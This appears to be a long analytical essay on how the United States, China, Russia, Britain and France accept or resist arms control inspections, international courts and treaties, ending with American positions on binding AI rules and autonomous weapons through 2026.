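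On February 21, 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START but promised to respect its numerical limits. The Biden administration called the suspension legally invalid and, unlike Russia, offered to admit inspectors. It then withheld data and notifications it owed Russia under the treaty, arguing that Russia should not benefit from an agreement it refused to follow.

New START expired on February 5, 2026. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from an advocacy group, criticizes President Trump for declining Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's limits while the two countries negotiated a new agreement. Secretary of State Rubio called instead for a "new era" of arms control that included China.

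Nothing has replaced New START's limits or inspections. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported "handshake deal" to avoid drastic steps for six months. However, the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Садитесь, тройка!*, writes that the United States and Russia have not had even a tacit arrangement since the treaty expired. A few Cold War agreements on preventing accidental war remain in force. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China, and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks".

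China resists negotiating limits because its arsenal is much smaller, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). The American concern about China is reasonable, since a treaty with Russia alone would limit the United States while China kept building. But that concern is a better argument against another ten-year treaty than against Putin's offer of an informal freeze, which Trump could have accepted and ended whenever he wished.

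### Leaving other arms control treaties

American presidents had already left three arms control treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defenses against long-range missiles, so that each superpower would remain exposed to the other's retaliation. George W. Bush left it in June 2002 because he wanted defenses against countries such as North Korea and Iran, and he did not accuse Russia of breaking it. A month earlier, he and Putin had signed an agreement to cut deployed warheads, but it included no inspections of its own.

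The INF Treaty ended over a U.S. accusation that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, with a banned range. The United States gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). Russia said the missile's range was below 500 kilometers.

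Inspection rights under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty expired in 2001. NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* dates American complaints about Russian compliance from at least 2013. In January 2019 Russia displayed the canister of the disputed missile, but American officials stayed away, arguing that a display could not show how far the missile flew. They also objected that China had never joined the treaty and had built hundreds of missiles of the banned range. The United States left the treaty that August.

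Trump also withdrew the United States from the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. The treaty let members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. Trump cited Russian restrictions on flights, although European allies wanted the United States to stay. Congress had passed a law requiring the administration to notify it 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal, but the administration ignored it. The United States had accepted inspections under the treaty, but that did not ensure it would remain a member.

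### Chemical weapons inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to destroy their chemical weapons and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, and the United States ratified it on April 25, 1997, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999). OPCW inspectors have since visited private American chemical plants and monitored the military sites where the United States destroyed its weapons.

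On July 7, 2023, workers in Kentucky destroyed the last of the United States' declared chemical weapons stockpile, which had totaled more than 30,000 tons. The country had missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline of 2012, partly because people living near the sites opposed burning the weapons and Congress ordered a search for alternatives. But it completed the destruction under international monitoring, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it generally refuses outside checks.

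Congress wrote protections for the United States into a 1998 law. To address Robert Bork's objection about unreasonable searches, the government must ask a plant's owner for consent and normally needs a warrant if the owner refuses. The law also requires an FBI agent to accompany the inspectors, except at weapons destruction sites, and bars environmental and workplace safety officials from joining them. Courts cannot review a president's objection to an individual inspector, and samples may not leave the country for analysis.

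The law goes further in a section published on govinfo, which lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The convention gives governments no such power. They may protect secrets by covering equipment or restricting access to certain rooms, but they must still help inspectors settle the question that prompted the inspection. A president who refused an inspection altogether could therefore breach the treaty while complying with American law.

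No president is publicly known to have used this power. In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a "challenge inspection" of another member's suspicious site, the convention's most intrusive procedure. In 2002, the United States led a successful campaign to remove the OPCW's director-general, José Bustani. U.S. officials accused him of mismanagement, while he said he was removed for trying to bring Iraq into the convention before the war. An international labor tribunal later ruled his dismissal unlawful.

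### The national security exclusion

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. It does not require this of the United States, which had nuclear weapons before the treaty. Countries such as West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, so in 1967 President Johnson offered to open American facilities too. An agreement carrying out his promise took effect in 1980.

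The agreement excludes facilities with "direct national security significance". A second agreement, which took effect in 2009, gives the IAEA more information and access but also excludes activities with direct national security significance and associated locations and information. The United States alone decides what falls within the exclusion. It can also admit inspectors to part of a site under restrictions instead of keeping them out.

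This exclusion is legally safer than the president's power under the chemical weapons law, because the IAEA agreed to it in advance, so using it does not breach the agreement. But inspections that leave out the weapons program cannot show whether the United States is limiting its nuclear weapons. The IAEA has little reason to spend much money confirming that a declared nuclear power has nuclear material, and it has inspected only a small fraction of the facilities available to it. At times it has selected just one, a store of surplus plutonium in South Carolina.

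### Rejecting inspections for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States ratified in 1975, does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union also joined but secretly ran a huge biological weapons program. In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol that would require them to declare certain laboratories and factories, receive visits and allow investigations of suspected breaches.

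On July 25, 2001, the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told negotiators that the United States could not support the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, even with changes. He argued that the protocol would not help anyone verify compliance, that on-site visits could expose American biodefense secrets and companies' confidential information, and that it might weaken controls on exports of dangerous equipment. That December, John Bolton tried to end the negotiating group's mandate.

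Mahley's technical objection was serious. Inspectors can measure a missile's length, but a fermentation tank can make either a vaccine or a weapon, and its operators can clean it before a visit. Other Western governments still thought declarations and visits would make cheating harder, and the United States rejected the protocol without proposing other binding inspections.

American concern about secrecy became easier to understand in September 2001, when the New York Times revealed that the CIA had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and that the Pentagon secretly planned to produce a vaccine-resistant form of anthrax. Officials said the projects were defensive and lawful, but they would have been awkward to explain to foreign inspectors. In September 2025 Trump proposed using AI to help verify the Biological Weapons Convention, but he did not revive the rejected protocol.

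### Obeying trade judges

Unlike the arms control treaties, the World Trade Organization (WTO) exposed the United States to binding rulings by outsiders. The United States joined through an ordinary law passed in 1994. If a member complained about American trade policy, a panel of experts heard the case, and the loser could appeal to a permanent Appellate Body. Rulings took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. If the loser did not comply, the winner could get permission to impose tariffs in return.

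The United States changed its policies after losing several important cases at the World Trade Organization. President George W. Bush imposed tariffs on steel in 2002 and lifted them in December 2003, a month after the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against them and shortly before European countries could put tariffs on $2.2 billion of American goods. In 2004 Congress repealed a tax break for exporters after European retaliation had begun. In 2015 it repealed rules requiring origin labels on beef and pork, after Canada and Mexico had won the right to about $1 billion a year in trade retaliation.

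Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 100,000 people, had less success. It won a case in 2005 against American restrictions on online gambling, and arbitrators later allowed it to retaliate by $21 million a year. The United States never changed its law to comply, and more than 15 years later the two countries had still not settled. The comparison is imperfect, since Congress may have cared more about gambling than about meat labels, but it fits Goldsmith and Posner's view that states comply when another country can do them real harm if they refuse.

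American officials gradually turned against the WTO's Appellate Body. They complained that it missed deadlines, treated its earlier rulings as binding precedent and invented obligations that members had never accepted, especially limits on tariffs against unfairly cheap imports. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016, and the Trump administration then blocked every appointment. In December 2019 the body fell below the three members it needed to hear a new appeal, and the Biden administration also blocked appointments.

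Panels still hear cases, but a losing government can now prevent a ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body with no members. The United States did this after a panel ruled in December 2022 against the steel and aluminum tariffs that Trump had justified on national security grounds. Biden's officials also argued that the WTO could not review a national security claim. The complaints about the judges had some merit, but blocking all appointments freed the United States from final rulings in every new dispute, including those unrelated to the complaints.

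### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The Senate approved it 83 to 0. The Reagan administration had calculated that the United States would gain far more from fewer skin cancers than it would spend on replacing the chemicals, and leading American manufacturers supported an international agreement. The protocol also restricts trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which gave reluctant governments a reason to join.

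Two-thirds of the Montreal Protocol's members can vote to speed up cuts in chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds every member without new ratifications. Reagan accepted this although he had objected to a similar power in the law of the sea convention. This suggests that he cared at least as much about what a majority might do as about the principle of consent.

The United States secured exemptions for uses such as asthma inhalers and, for many years, a pesticide used on strawberries and tomatoes. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the treaty's members about such exemptions were not law that American judges could enforce.

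The 2016 Kigali Amendment extended the Montreal Protocol to require cuts in hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. American chemical companies supported it because they had developed substitutes. Congress had already ordered similar cuts in 2020, so ratification required little new domestic policy. The Senate approved the amendment by 69 votes to 27 in September 2022, and the United States ratified it the following month.

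### Does acceptance follow mutual vulnerability?

| Agreement | Reciprocity | Independent judge | American exemptions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Equal rights for both sides | None | Inspectors stayed outside the Utah plant | The United States left in 2019 |
| New START | Equal inspection quotas | None | Temporary exemptions for facilities | Russia suspended it in 2023, and it expired in 2026 |
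| Chemical Weapons Convention | Same rules for all members | No compulsory court | The president may refuse inspections under American law | In force; stockpile destroyed in 2023 |
| IAEA agreements | None from the IAEA or a rival | None for the exclusion | National security exclusion | In force |
| Biological weapons protocol | Same rules for all members | No compulsory court | None, since it stayed out | The United States rejected it in 2001 |
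| WTO | Equal right to sue and retaliate | Panels and the Appellate Body | Claims the right to judge its own security needs | Appeals stopped in 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol | All cut, but poorer countries get more time | None | Certain uses of banned chemicals | In force; amendment ratified in 2022 |

One explanation for these choices is that the United States accepts limits when another country could otherwise hurt it. The two nuclear treaties fit this explanation well, and so does the difference in how the United States treated Europe and Antigua at the WTO. The United States also left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when Russia was weak and American power was near its height. It had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and did not believe that inspections would disarm anyone else.

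The IAEA agreements do not fit the theory, because the United States opened its facilities without gaining the right to inspect anyone else's. It did so to persuade its allies to accept inspections, as Ikenberry would expect of a leading state seeking cooperation, and the national security exclusion meant it gave up little. Destroying the chemical stockpile is also weak evidence for the theory, since Congress ordered most of it destroyed in 1985, before the convention existed.

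Mutual vulnerability alone does not explain why Trump did not accept Putin's offer when New START ended, because Russia could destroy the United States as easily in 2026 as in 2010. By 2026, however, the United States would have received less in return for limiting itself in a deal with Russia alone, because China was building more weapons and Russia had stopped admitting inspectors. Mutual vulnerability seems to make an agreement attractive only when the limits cover the rivals that matter and each side can check the others.

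Even in the arms control and trade agreements it has joined, the United States has been more willing to accept inspections than judicial rulings. New START allowed Russian inspectors to count American warheads, but not to rule that the United States had broken the treaty. The WTO's Appellate Body could rule that American tariffs broke trade rules, and administrations of both parties blocked appointments to it.

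## How China and Russia treat the same courts and treaties

Like the United States, China and Russia resist international courts, although Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin don't need the two-thirds Senate vote that an American president needs to join a treaty. If all three countries behave alike, power may explain their behavior better than the American Constitution does. Britain and France are a useful test of this explanation because they also have nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council.

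### Where the five permanent members stand

The first two rows of the table follow the UN treaty database's entries *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* and *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*. The last row counts the nine treaties that the UN calls its core human rights instruments.

| Instrument | United States | China | Russia | Britain | France |
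|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome Statute | Signed 2000, renounced 2002 | Never signed | Signed 2000, renounced 2016 | Ratified 2001 | Ratified 2000 |
| World Court's general jurisdiction | Ended acceptance in 1986 | Does not accept | Never accepted | Accepts, with exclusions | Ended acceptance in 1974 |
| Law of the Sea Convention | Outside | Joined 1996 | Joined 1997 | Joined 1997 | Joined 1996 |
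| Landmine treaty | Outside | Outside | Outside | Ratified 1998 | Ratified 1998 |
| Cluster munitions treaty | Outside | Outside | Outside | Ratified 2010 | Ratified 2009 |
| Nuclear test ban | Signed 1996 | Signed 1996 | Ratified 2000, revoked 2023 | Ratified 1998 | Ratified 1998 |
| Core human rights treaties | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

On the criminal court, the two weapons bans and nuclear tests, the United States now has much the same status as China and Russia. But it is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council that is not a party to the law of the sea convention or the conventions on women, children, disability, and economic and social rights. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has never ratified it.

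The UN database lists only 73 countries that accept the World Court's general jurisdiction, fewer than four in ten UN members, so staying outside it is not particular to great powers. China's Nationalist government accepted it in 1946, but the People's Republic disowned that acceptance in 1972, after taking over China's UN seat.

Ratifying human rights treaties may constrain Chinese and Russian leaders very little, because a government that controls its own courts need not fear that a judge will enforce a treaty. American senators have more reason to worry about judges. But the United States could address that worry by making these treaties non-self-executing, as it did with the three it joined, so the worry does not fully explain why it stayed out of the rest.

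### Two rulings under the law of the sea

China and Russia have both lost cases under the Law of the Sea Convention. Members must let a court or arbitrators settle most disputes, but they may exclude a few subjects. All four permanent members of the UN Security Council that have joined the convention exclude military activities.

In 2006 China also excluded disputes over sea boundaries and historic titles. When the Philippines sued in January 2013, it therefore avoided asking who owned the islands in the South China Sea or where to draw a boundary. It asked, for example, whether certain reefs could give whoever owned them rights over the sea out to 200 miles. China refused to take part and argued that these questions were really about ownership and boundaries.

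On July 12, 2016, the arbitrators ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources within the "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the South China Sea. They also found that China had unlawfully interfered with Philippine fishing and oil exploration. China declared the award null and void. Its objection to the arbitrators' jurisdiction was serious, since the questions the Philippines raised matter mainly because of the dispute over ownership. But the convention lets a tribunal decide whether it has jurisdiction, and China accepted that rule when it joined.

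American officials have repeatedly told China to obey the 2016 South China Sea award. The principle of state consent supports this demand, because China agreed to compulsory arbitration and the United States did not, though it looks odd coming from a country outside the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. China's rejection of the award is more comparable to the American rejection of the Nicaragua ruling.

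Russia's case began in September 2013, when Greenpeace activists tried to climb a Russian oil platform in the Arctic. Russian forces boarded their ship, the *Arctic Sunrise*, and detained all 30 people aboard. The Netherlands, where the ship was registered, sued. Russia refused to appear, citing its exclusion of disputes about law enforcement. The convention's court in Hamburg read that exclusion narrowly and in November ordered Russia to release the ship and crew in return for a bond of €3.6 million.

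Russia never accepted the order, but the activists went home after its parliament passed an amnesty in December, and the ship left the following summer. Arbitrators later awarded the Netherlands about €5.4 million. In 2019 the two governments announced a settlement under which Russia paid €2.7 million. Russia thus did much of what the judges wanted while denying that they could require it. China did nothing comparable in the South China Sea, where complying would have meant giving up claims to fish, oil and strategic waters. Goldsmith and Posner would expect that difference, since Russia gave up little by releasing a protest ship.

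### Russia joins, disobeys and leaves

After the Cold War, Russia accepted far more outside judgment than the United States ever has. In 1998 it ratified the European Convention on Human Rights, which let anyone under Russian jurisdiction sue the state before the European Court of Human Rights. Russia often paid the compensation the court awarded but seldom corrected the underlying abuses. In 2015 it passed a law allowing its Constitutional Court to declare the European court's rulings unenforceable. The Constitutional Court soon blocked an award of almost €1.9 billion to former shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the state had broken up.

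The Council of Europe, the organization behind the convention, expelled Russia on March 16, 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia had announced the day before that it was leaving. It stopped being a party to the convention that September, with more than 17,000 cases against it still pending at the court in Strasbourg. Its parliament decided to ignore any judgment that took effect after March 15. In 2025, Russia also left the European treaty that lets inspectors visit prisons.

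In March 2022, the World Court ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, but Russia continued. Ukraine could bring the case only because the Soviet Union had withdrawn its reservation to Article IX of the Genocide Convention in 1989. The United States and China still have such reservations, which shield them from lawsuits under the convention.

Russia's dealings with the ICC look more like the American record. According to Kyiv Post, Putin ordered officials in November 2016 to notify the UN that Russia would not join, a day after the court published a report classifying Russia's annexation of Crimea as an occupation. The decree, quoted in The Moscow Times' *Russia to Withdraw From the International Criminal Court*, states Russia's intention "to no longer be a party", although Russia had signed the treaty without ratifying it. Legally, the notice resembled John Bolton's letter of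 2002. Neither could stop the court from investigating crimes on the territory of countries that had accepted its authority.

Russia also retaliated against court officials. After the ICC issued its warrant for Putin in 2023, Russian police put the prosecutor and several judges on a wanted list. When the United States sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane, in August 2026, Russia was the only other country to have done so, according to *US imposes new sanctions on ICC president, senior lawyer* (Shelton, 2026).

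### The test ban as a copy of American policy

Russian leaders cited American conduct when they revoked Russia's ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty. Meduza (2023) reports that Valentina Matvienko, speaker of the upper house, called the treaty "a sham" if the United States took no steps to meet its commitments. Putin signed the law on November 2, 2023. In a letter printed in the United Nations' *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2023), Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that Russia would remain a signatory and keep working with the organization preparing for the treaty to take effect.

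By revoking its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty, Russia adopted the same formal status as the United States. Secretary of State Antony Blinken called the move "a significant step in the wrong direction", according to *Putin revokes Russia’s ratification of nuclear test ban treaty*. His criticism was hard to make convincingly because the United States had never ratified the treaty itself.

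The American refusal to ratify the nuclear test ban treaty gave Russia an excuse to withdraw its own ratification, but it does not explain the timing. Russia had ratified the treaty in 2000, a year after the Senate rejected it. Kuramitsu (2023), in *Russia ‘Deratifies’ Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, connects the reversal to worsening relations over the war in Ukraine.

### Is it worse to refuse or to disobey?

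If countries are judged by whether they keep their promises, China's rejection of the 2016 South China Sea award is worse than the American absence from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. China joined the convention and then disobeyed it, whereas the United States never joined, and its navy follows most of the rules.

Joining a treaty or court can still help those with claims against the state that joins. The Netherlands had a claim to settle only because Russia was a member, and thousands of Russians received compensation through the European Court of Human Rights before 2022. Americans have no comparable court outside their own country. The United States signed the American Convention on Human Rights in 1977 but never ratified it, so the Inter-American Court cannot hear cases against it.

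Countries also don't divide neatly into those that refuse to accept courts and those that disobey their rulings. The United States disobeyed the World Court over Nicaragua and José Medellín. China has generally changed its rules after losing trade cases, at least formally. When American vetoes disabled the WTO's Appellate Body, China joined the EU and others in setting up a substitute in 2020, while the United States stayed out. China rejects international judges on territory but accepts them on trade, where its exporters benefit from predictable rules.

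### Britain and France accept more

After the 2016 award, the political scientist Graham Allison argued that no permanent member of the Security Council had ever accepted an international court's ruling that it thought infringed its sovereignty or national security. Britain may be a counterexample. In September 1999 the Strasbourg court ruled against Britain's ban on gay people in the armed forces, which the government had defended as necessary for military effectiveness, and the government lifted the ban within four months.

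Britain's treatment of the ICC is a better test. Britain first resisted an independent court, but it joined the states campaigning for one after Tony Blair took office in 1997, according to Defence24's *APEC 2026* (2026). It then became a member and sent troops to Iraq. In 2014 the prosecutor reopened a preliminary examination of British soldiers' conduct there. Her final report, in December 2020, found a reasonable basis to believe that they had killed and tortured prisoners. She closed the examination because she could not show that British authorities had shielded the suspects from justice.

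Britain answered the prosecutor's questions and did not threaten her staff. After critics warned that a bill limiting prosecutions of soldiers could lead to cases in The Hague, Britain amended it to exempt war crimes and torture from the limits. Human rights groups had reason to be dissatisfied, since British inquiries into thousands of allegations had produced almost no prosecutions. But complementarity still protected Britain, which weakens the American case for staying out of the court. It would give less protection to an officially approved program like the CIA's.

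Britain also accepts the World Court's general jurisdiction, but it has narrowed its terms. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued Britain for failing to negotiate nuclear disarmament. The judges split eight to eight in October 2016, and their president's casting vote ended the case. The government then rewrote its declaration to require six months' notice of any claim, according to Parallel Parliament's *International Court of Justice* (2017). It also excluded disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four recognized nuclear powers consent to the court's jurisdiction and take part in the case. Britain can end its acceptance at any time by giving notice, according to the declaration printed in the International Court of Justice's *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2017).

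France has been more guarded. According to Defence24, it supported the Rome Statute only after winning the right to exempt its citizens from the court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years. France used this exemption when it ratified the statute but gave it up early, in 2008. In November 2024, its foreign ministry said that Netanyahu had immunity from the ICC's warrant because Israel was not a member, a view that few of the court's other members had expressed so openly.

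Nuclear weapons and a veto therefore do not stop a country from joining the court. But Britain and France are also weaker than the United States, their governments can usually get treaties through parliament with a simple majority, and they had already been subject to the European Court of Human Rights for decades. Krisch would stress the first difference, Moravcsik the second and Koh the third. Five countries are too few to show which difference matters most.

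### The multilateralism index

The Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a group of research institutions founded under UN auspices, ranks all 193 UN members by their support for the UN system. Its index combines six measures into a score from 0 to 100:

- how many major UN treaties a country has ratified
- how often it votes with the majority in the General Assembly
- how many UN organizations it belongs to
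- how involved it is in armed conflicts, and how militarized it is
- how much it uses sanctions that the Security Council has not authorized
- how much it contributes to the UN budget and to development aid

In the 2025 edition, Barbados came first and the United States last, as they had the year before.

The index ranks the United States below North Korea, and below Russia at a time when Russia was ignoring the World Court's order to suspend its invasion. It gives credit for ratifying a treaty, not for obeying it, so it favors governments that join treaties and violate them over those that comply without joining. Its sanctions measure also lowers a country's score for punishing Russia over that invasion. Voting with the majority is also a doubtful sign of support for the UN, because a government can oppose a resolution out of respect for the institution.

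The index fairly summarizes how often the United States differs from other governments, but it cannot show whether the United States respects international law less than China or Russia does.

### What the three leaders declared at Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin issued a four-point "Declaration toward Peace" after they met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the English text:

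1. As permanent members of the Security Council, the three countries commit to reforming the UN so that it can respond better to global challenges.
2. They plan to produce and supply more refined petroleum products.
3. They recognize "state consent and respect for immunities of State officials" as paramount, and agree that the ICC and similar bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction".
4. They reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

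All five permanent members had jointly issued the sentence about nuclear war in January 2022. The third point was new, and Britain and France were not at the meeting.

The declaration is political and creates no legal obligations. Putin said afterward that nobody would have to comply with it, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Proposes ICC Protections at Summit*. Dmitry Novikov, a senior member of the Russian parliament's foreign affairs committee, told the Russian news site Podmoskovye Segodnya that it was a statement of intent with no deadlines, monitoring or need for ratification. JNS's *Trump, Xi and Putin issue ‘peace declaration’ at historic summit* notes that the declaration also names no action against the court. The Rome Statute is unchanged, and the warrant for Putin remains in force.

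The third point combines two objections. Requiring state consent would protect every citizen of a non-member, including the lowest-ranking soldiers, while immunity would protect only officials. Article 27 of the Rome Statute rules out immunity before the ICC. In 2002 the World Court held that a serving foreign minister is immune from other countries' courts, but that certain international courts might still try him. The United States has also applied immunity narrowly. In January 2026 its forces seized Nicolás Maduro and took him to New York for trial, on the view that he was not Venezuela's legitimate president.

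The declaration makes the American position on consent more consistent than it was under Biden, because Trump has now extended the objection to cases against Russians. Doing so harmed the Ukrainian victims whose case the United States had supported.

The declaration supports explanations based on power, at least for courts. Three governments with very different constitutions agreed on a rule that would keep their officials from being tried in The Hague, and the veto already protects them from a Security Council referral. Their agreement fits well with Krisch's account and with the claim in *Universal Exceptionalism in International Law* that major powers all shape the law to suit themselves. Defence24 reads the third point as agreement that great powers should answer to nobody.

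The statement is limited evidence because it required almost nothing of the three leaders and their motives differed. Putin faces arrest, while the ICC has no publicly listed investigation of the Chinese government. Trump said in July that Rubio's campaign was meant to defend Netanyahu and others, not Trump himself, according to Anews' *UN defends International Criminal Court as ‘crucial’ for international justice* (2026). Biden led the same powerful country but chose to help the court pursue Putin. Power also cannot explain why the United States alone among the five has stayed out of the law of the sea convention and the convention on children's rights. The two-thirds rule and a determined minority of senators still explain those absences better.

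## American positions on binding AI rules since 2023

The Senate has never voted on a treaty about artificial intelligence, so a minority of senators has had no chance to block one. Presidents and their diplomats have decided which texts the United States would sign, refuse or vote for. Most of these texts were voluntary. The main exceptions are a European convention on AI, which will bind its members once it takes effect, and a proposed treaty on autonomous weapons, which governments have not agreed to negotiate.

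### Voluntary texts under Biden

In February 2023 the Biden administration published a political declaration on the military use of AI, which it revised that November. Governments that endorse it say they will use military AI in line with international law, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, test their systems, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 governments endorsed it, but China and Russia did not. The declaration creates no legal obligations and provides for no inspections. The February version called for human control over actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the November version left this out.

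In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. The resolution is not binding and excludes military uses. That July the United States supported a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe produced the binding convention. The United States is only an observer there, but it helped negotiate the text, which requires parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

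The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted the convention to cover private companies as well as governments. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) quotes an American proposal to cover only AI used "by or on behalf of the Party", meaning by or for public bodies. A government that wanted to include its companies could do so by declaration. Usually, a state that wants a narrower treaty duty has to ask for it publicly in a reservation, and the American proposal would have spared governments that embarrassment.

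The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* puts Canada and Japan on the American side of this dispute. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024), European countries wanted American support because the leading AI companies are American, but feared that letting the United States exempt those companies would fundamentally weaken the treaty.

The compromise that governments adopted in May 2024 lets members either apply the convention's obligations directly to companies or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks they create. The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show that the EU and Norway chose to apply the obligations directly, while Ukraine chose other measures. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, called the separate treatment of companies "a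 significant loophole".

The convention also leaves out national defense, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Those activities are still supposed to respect international human rights law, but the convention gives no court or inspector the power to check. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for national security and most private activity to limit the treaty's effect. Bradford and Posner's term "embedded exemptionalism" fits these exemptions well, because every member may use them but they most benefit a country with the leading AI companies and the largest military budget.

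The United States signed the convention on September 5, 2024, the day it opened for signature. Biden left office four months later without sending it to the Senate. The convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, according to LexBlog. By October 2026 only the EU, which is not a member of the Council, had ratified it.

Britain, Canada and Japan have also signed the convention without ratifying it, so the American delay is not unusual. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) discusses the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's description of the convention as "expressive hard law", meaning it is binding in form but so far mainly lets governments advertise their support. Ratification would start the work of a conference of members, which could gradually develop shared expectations about what the convention requires. The Dutch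 database records no American renunciation, so the United States still has a signatory's interim duty not to defeat the convention's purpose.

### Trump's refusals

Three weeks after Trump returned to office, Vice President JD Vance attended an AI summit in Paris. More than 70 governments and international bodies, including China, India and the EU, signed a statement there calling for AI to be open, ethical and safe. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The statement created no legal obligations, although Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* calls it a treaty in its headline. Vance said that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Since the statement regulated nothing, his objection makes more sense as a worry about where such statements might lead.

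In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against the members proposed for a UN scientific panel on AI, which writes reports and has no power over governments. The same month, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit in Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Common Dreams (2026).

The administration still joined some discussions. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, open to all 193 members. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) that the United States took part at working level. An adviser from Kratsios's office spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and liberty. The dialogue cannot make rules, so the United States took on no commitments by attending.

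On September 21, 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, according to the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group (Aguirre, 2026). Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* reports that the leaders called for binding safety measures because AI could outpace people's ability to control it. Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration.

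Trump told the General Assembly the next day that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He also said his government would call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, because "artificial" made it sound fake. Kratsios repeated the rejection in the Security Council on September 23. MeriTalk reported that he supported international dialogue but said a "global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future.

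China talks about cooperation more warmly. In July 2026, Xi Jinping said that no single country should dominate AI. That month, 29 countries signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which will probably be based in Shanghai. But a government can support an organization it expects to lead and still avoid limits on its own systems, and China stayed out of the September declaration.

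### Votes on autonomous weapons

Governments have come closest to negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without anyone approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what, when or where the weapon will strike.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or have effects nobody can predict, and restricts the rest. It does not want to ban every automatic weapon. Warships, for example, have long carried anti-missile systems that fire by themselves far from civilians, as its weapons specialist Laurent Gisel explains in Clubic's *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité*.

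The United States voted for the General Assembly's first two resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons. The first passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it and China abstained. The second passed a year later by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Under Trump, the United States began voting against such resolutions in November 2025. On October 29, 2026, the Assembly's First Committee called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted no, and China was among nine countries that abstained.

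The two presidents differed less than these votes suggest, because the resolutions changed too. The 2023 text requested a report from the Secretary-General, and the 2024 text arranged informal consultations. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) explains that the 2024 resolution did not order treaty negotiations because a few countries, notably the United States, "vigorously opposed" them. Biden's diplomats could vote yes partly because they had already helped keep treaty negotiations out of the text.

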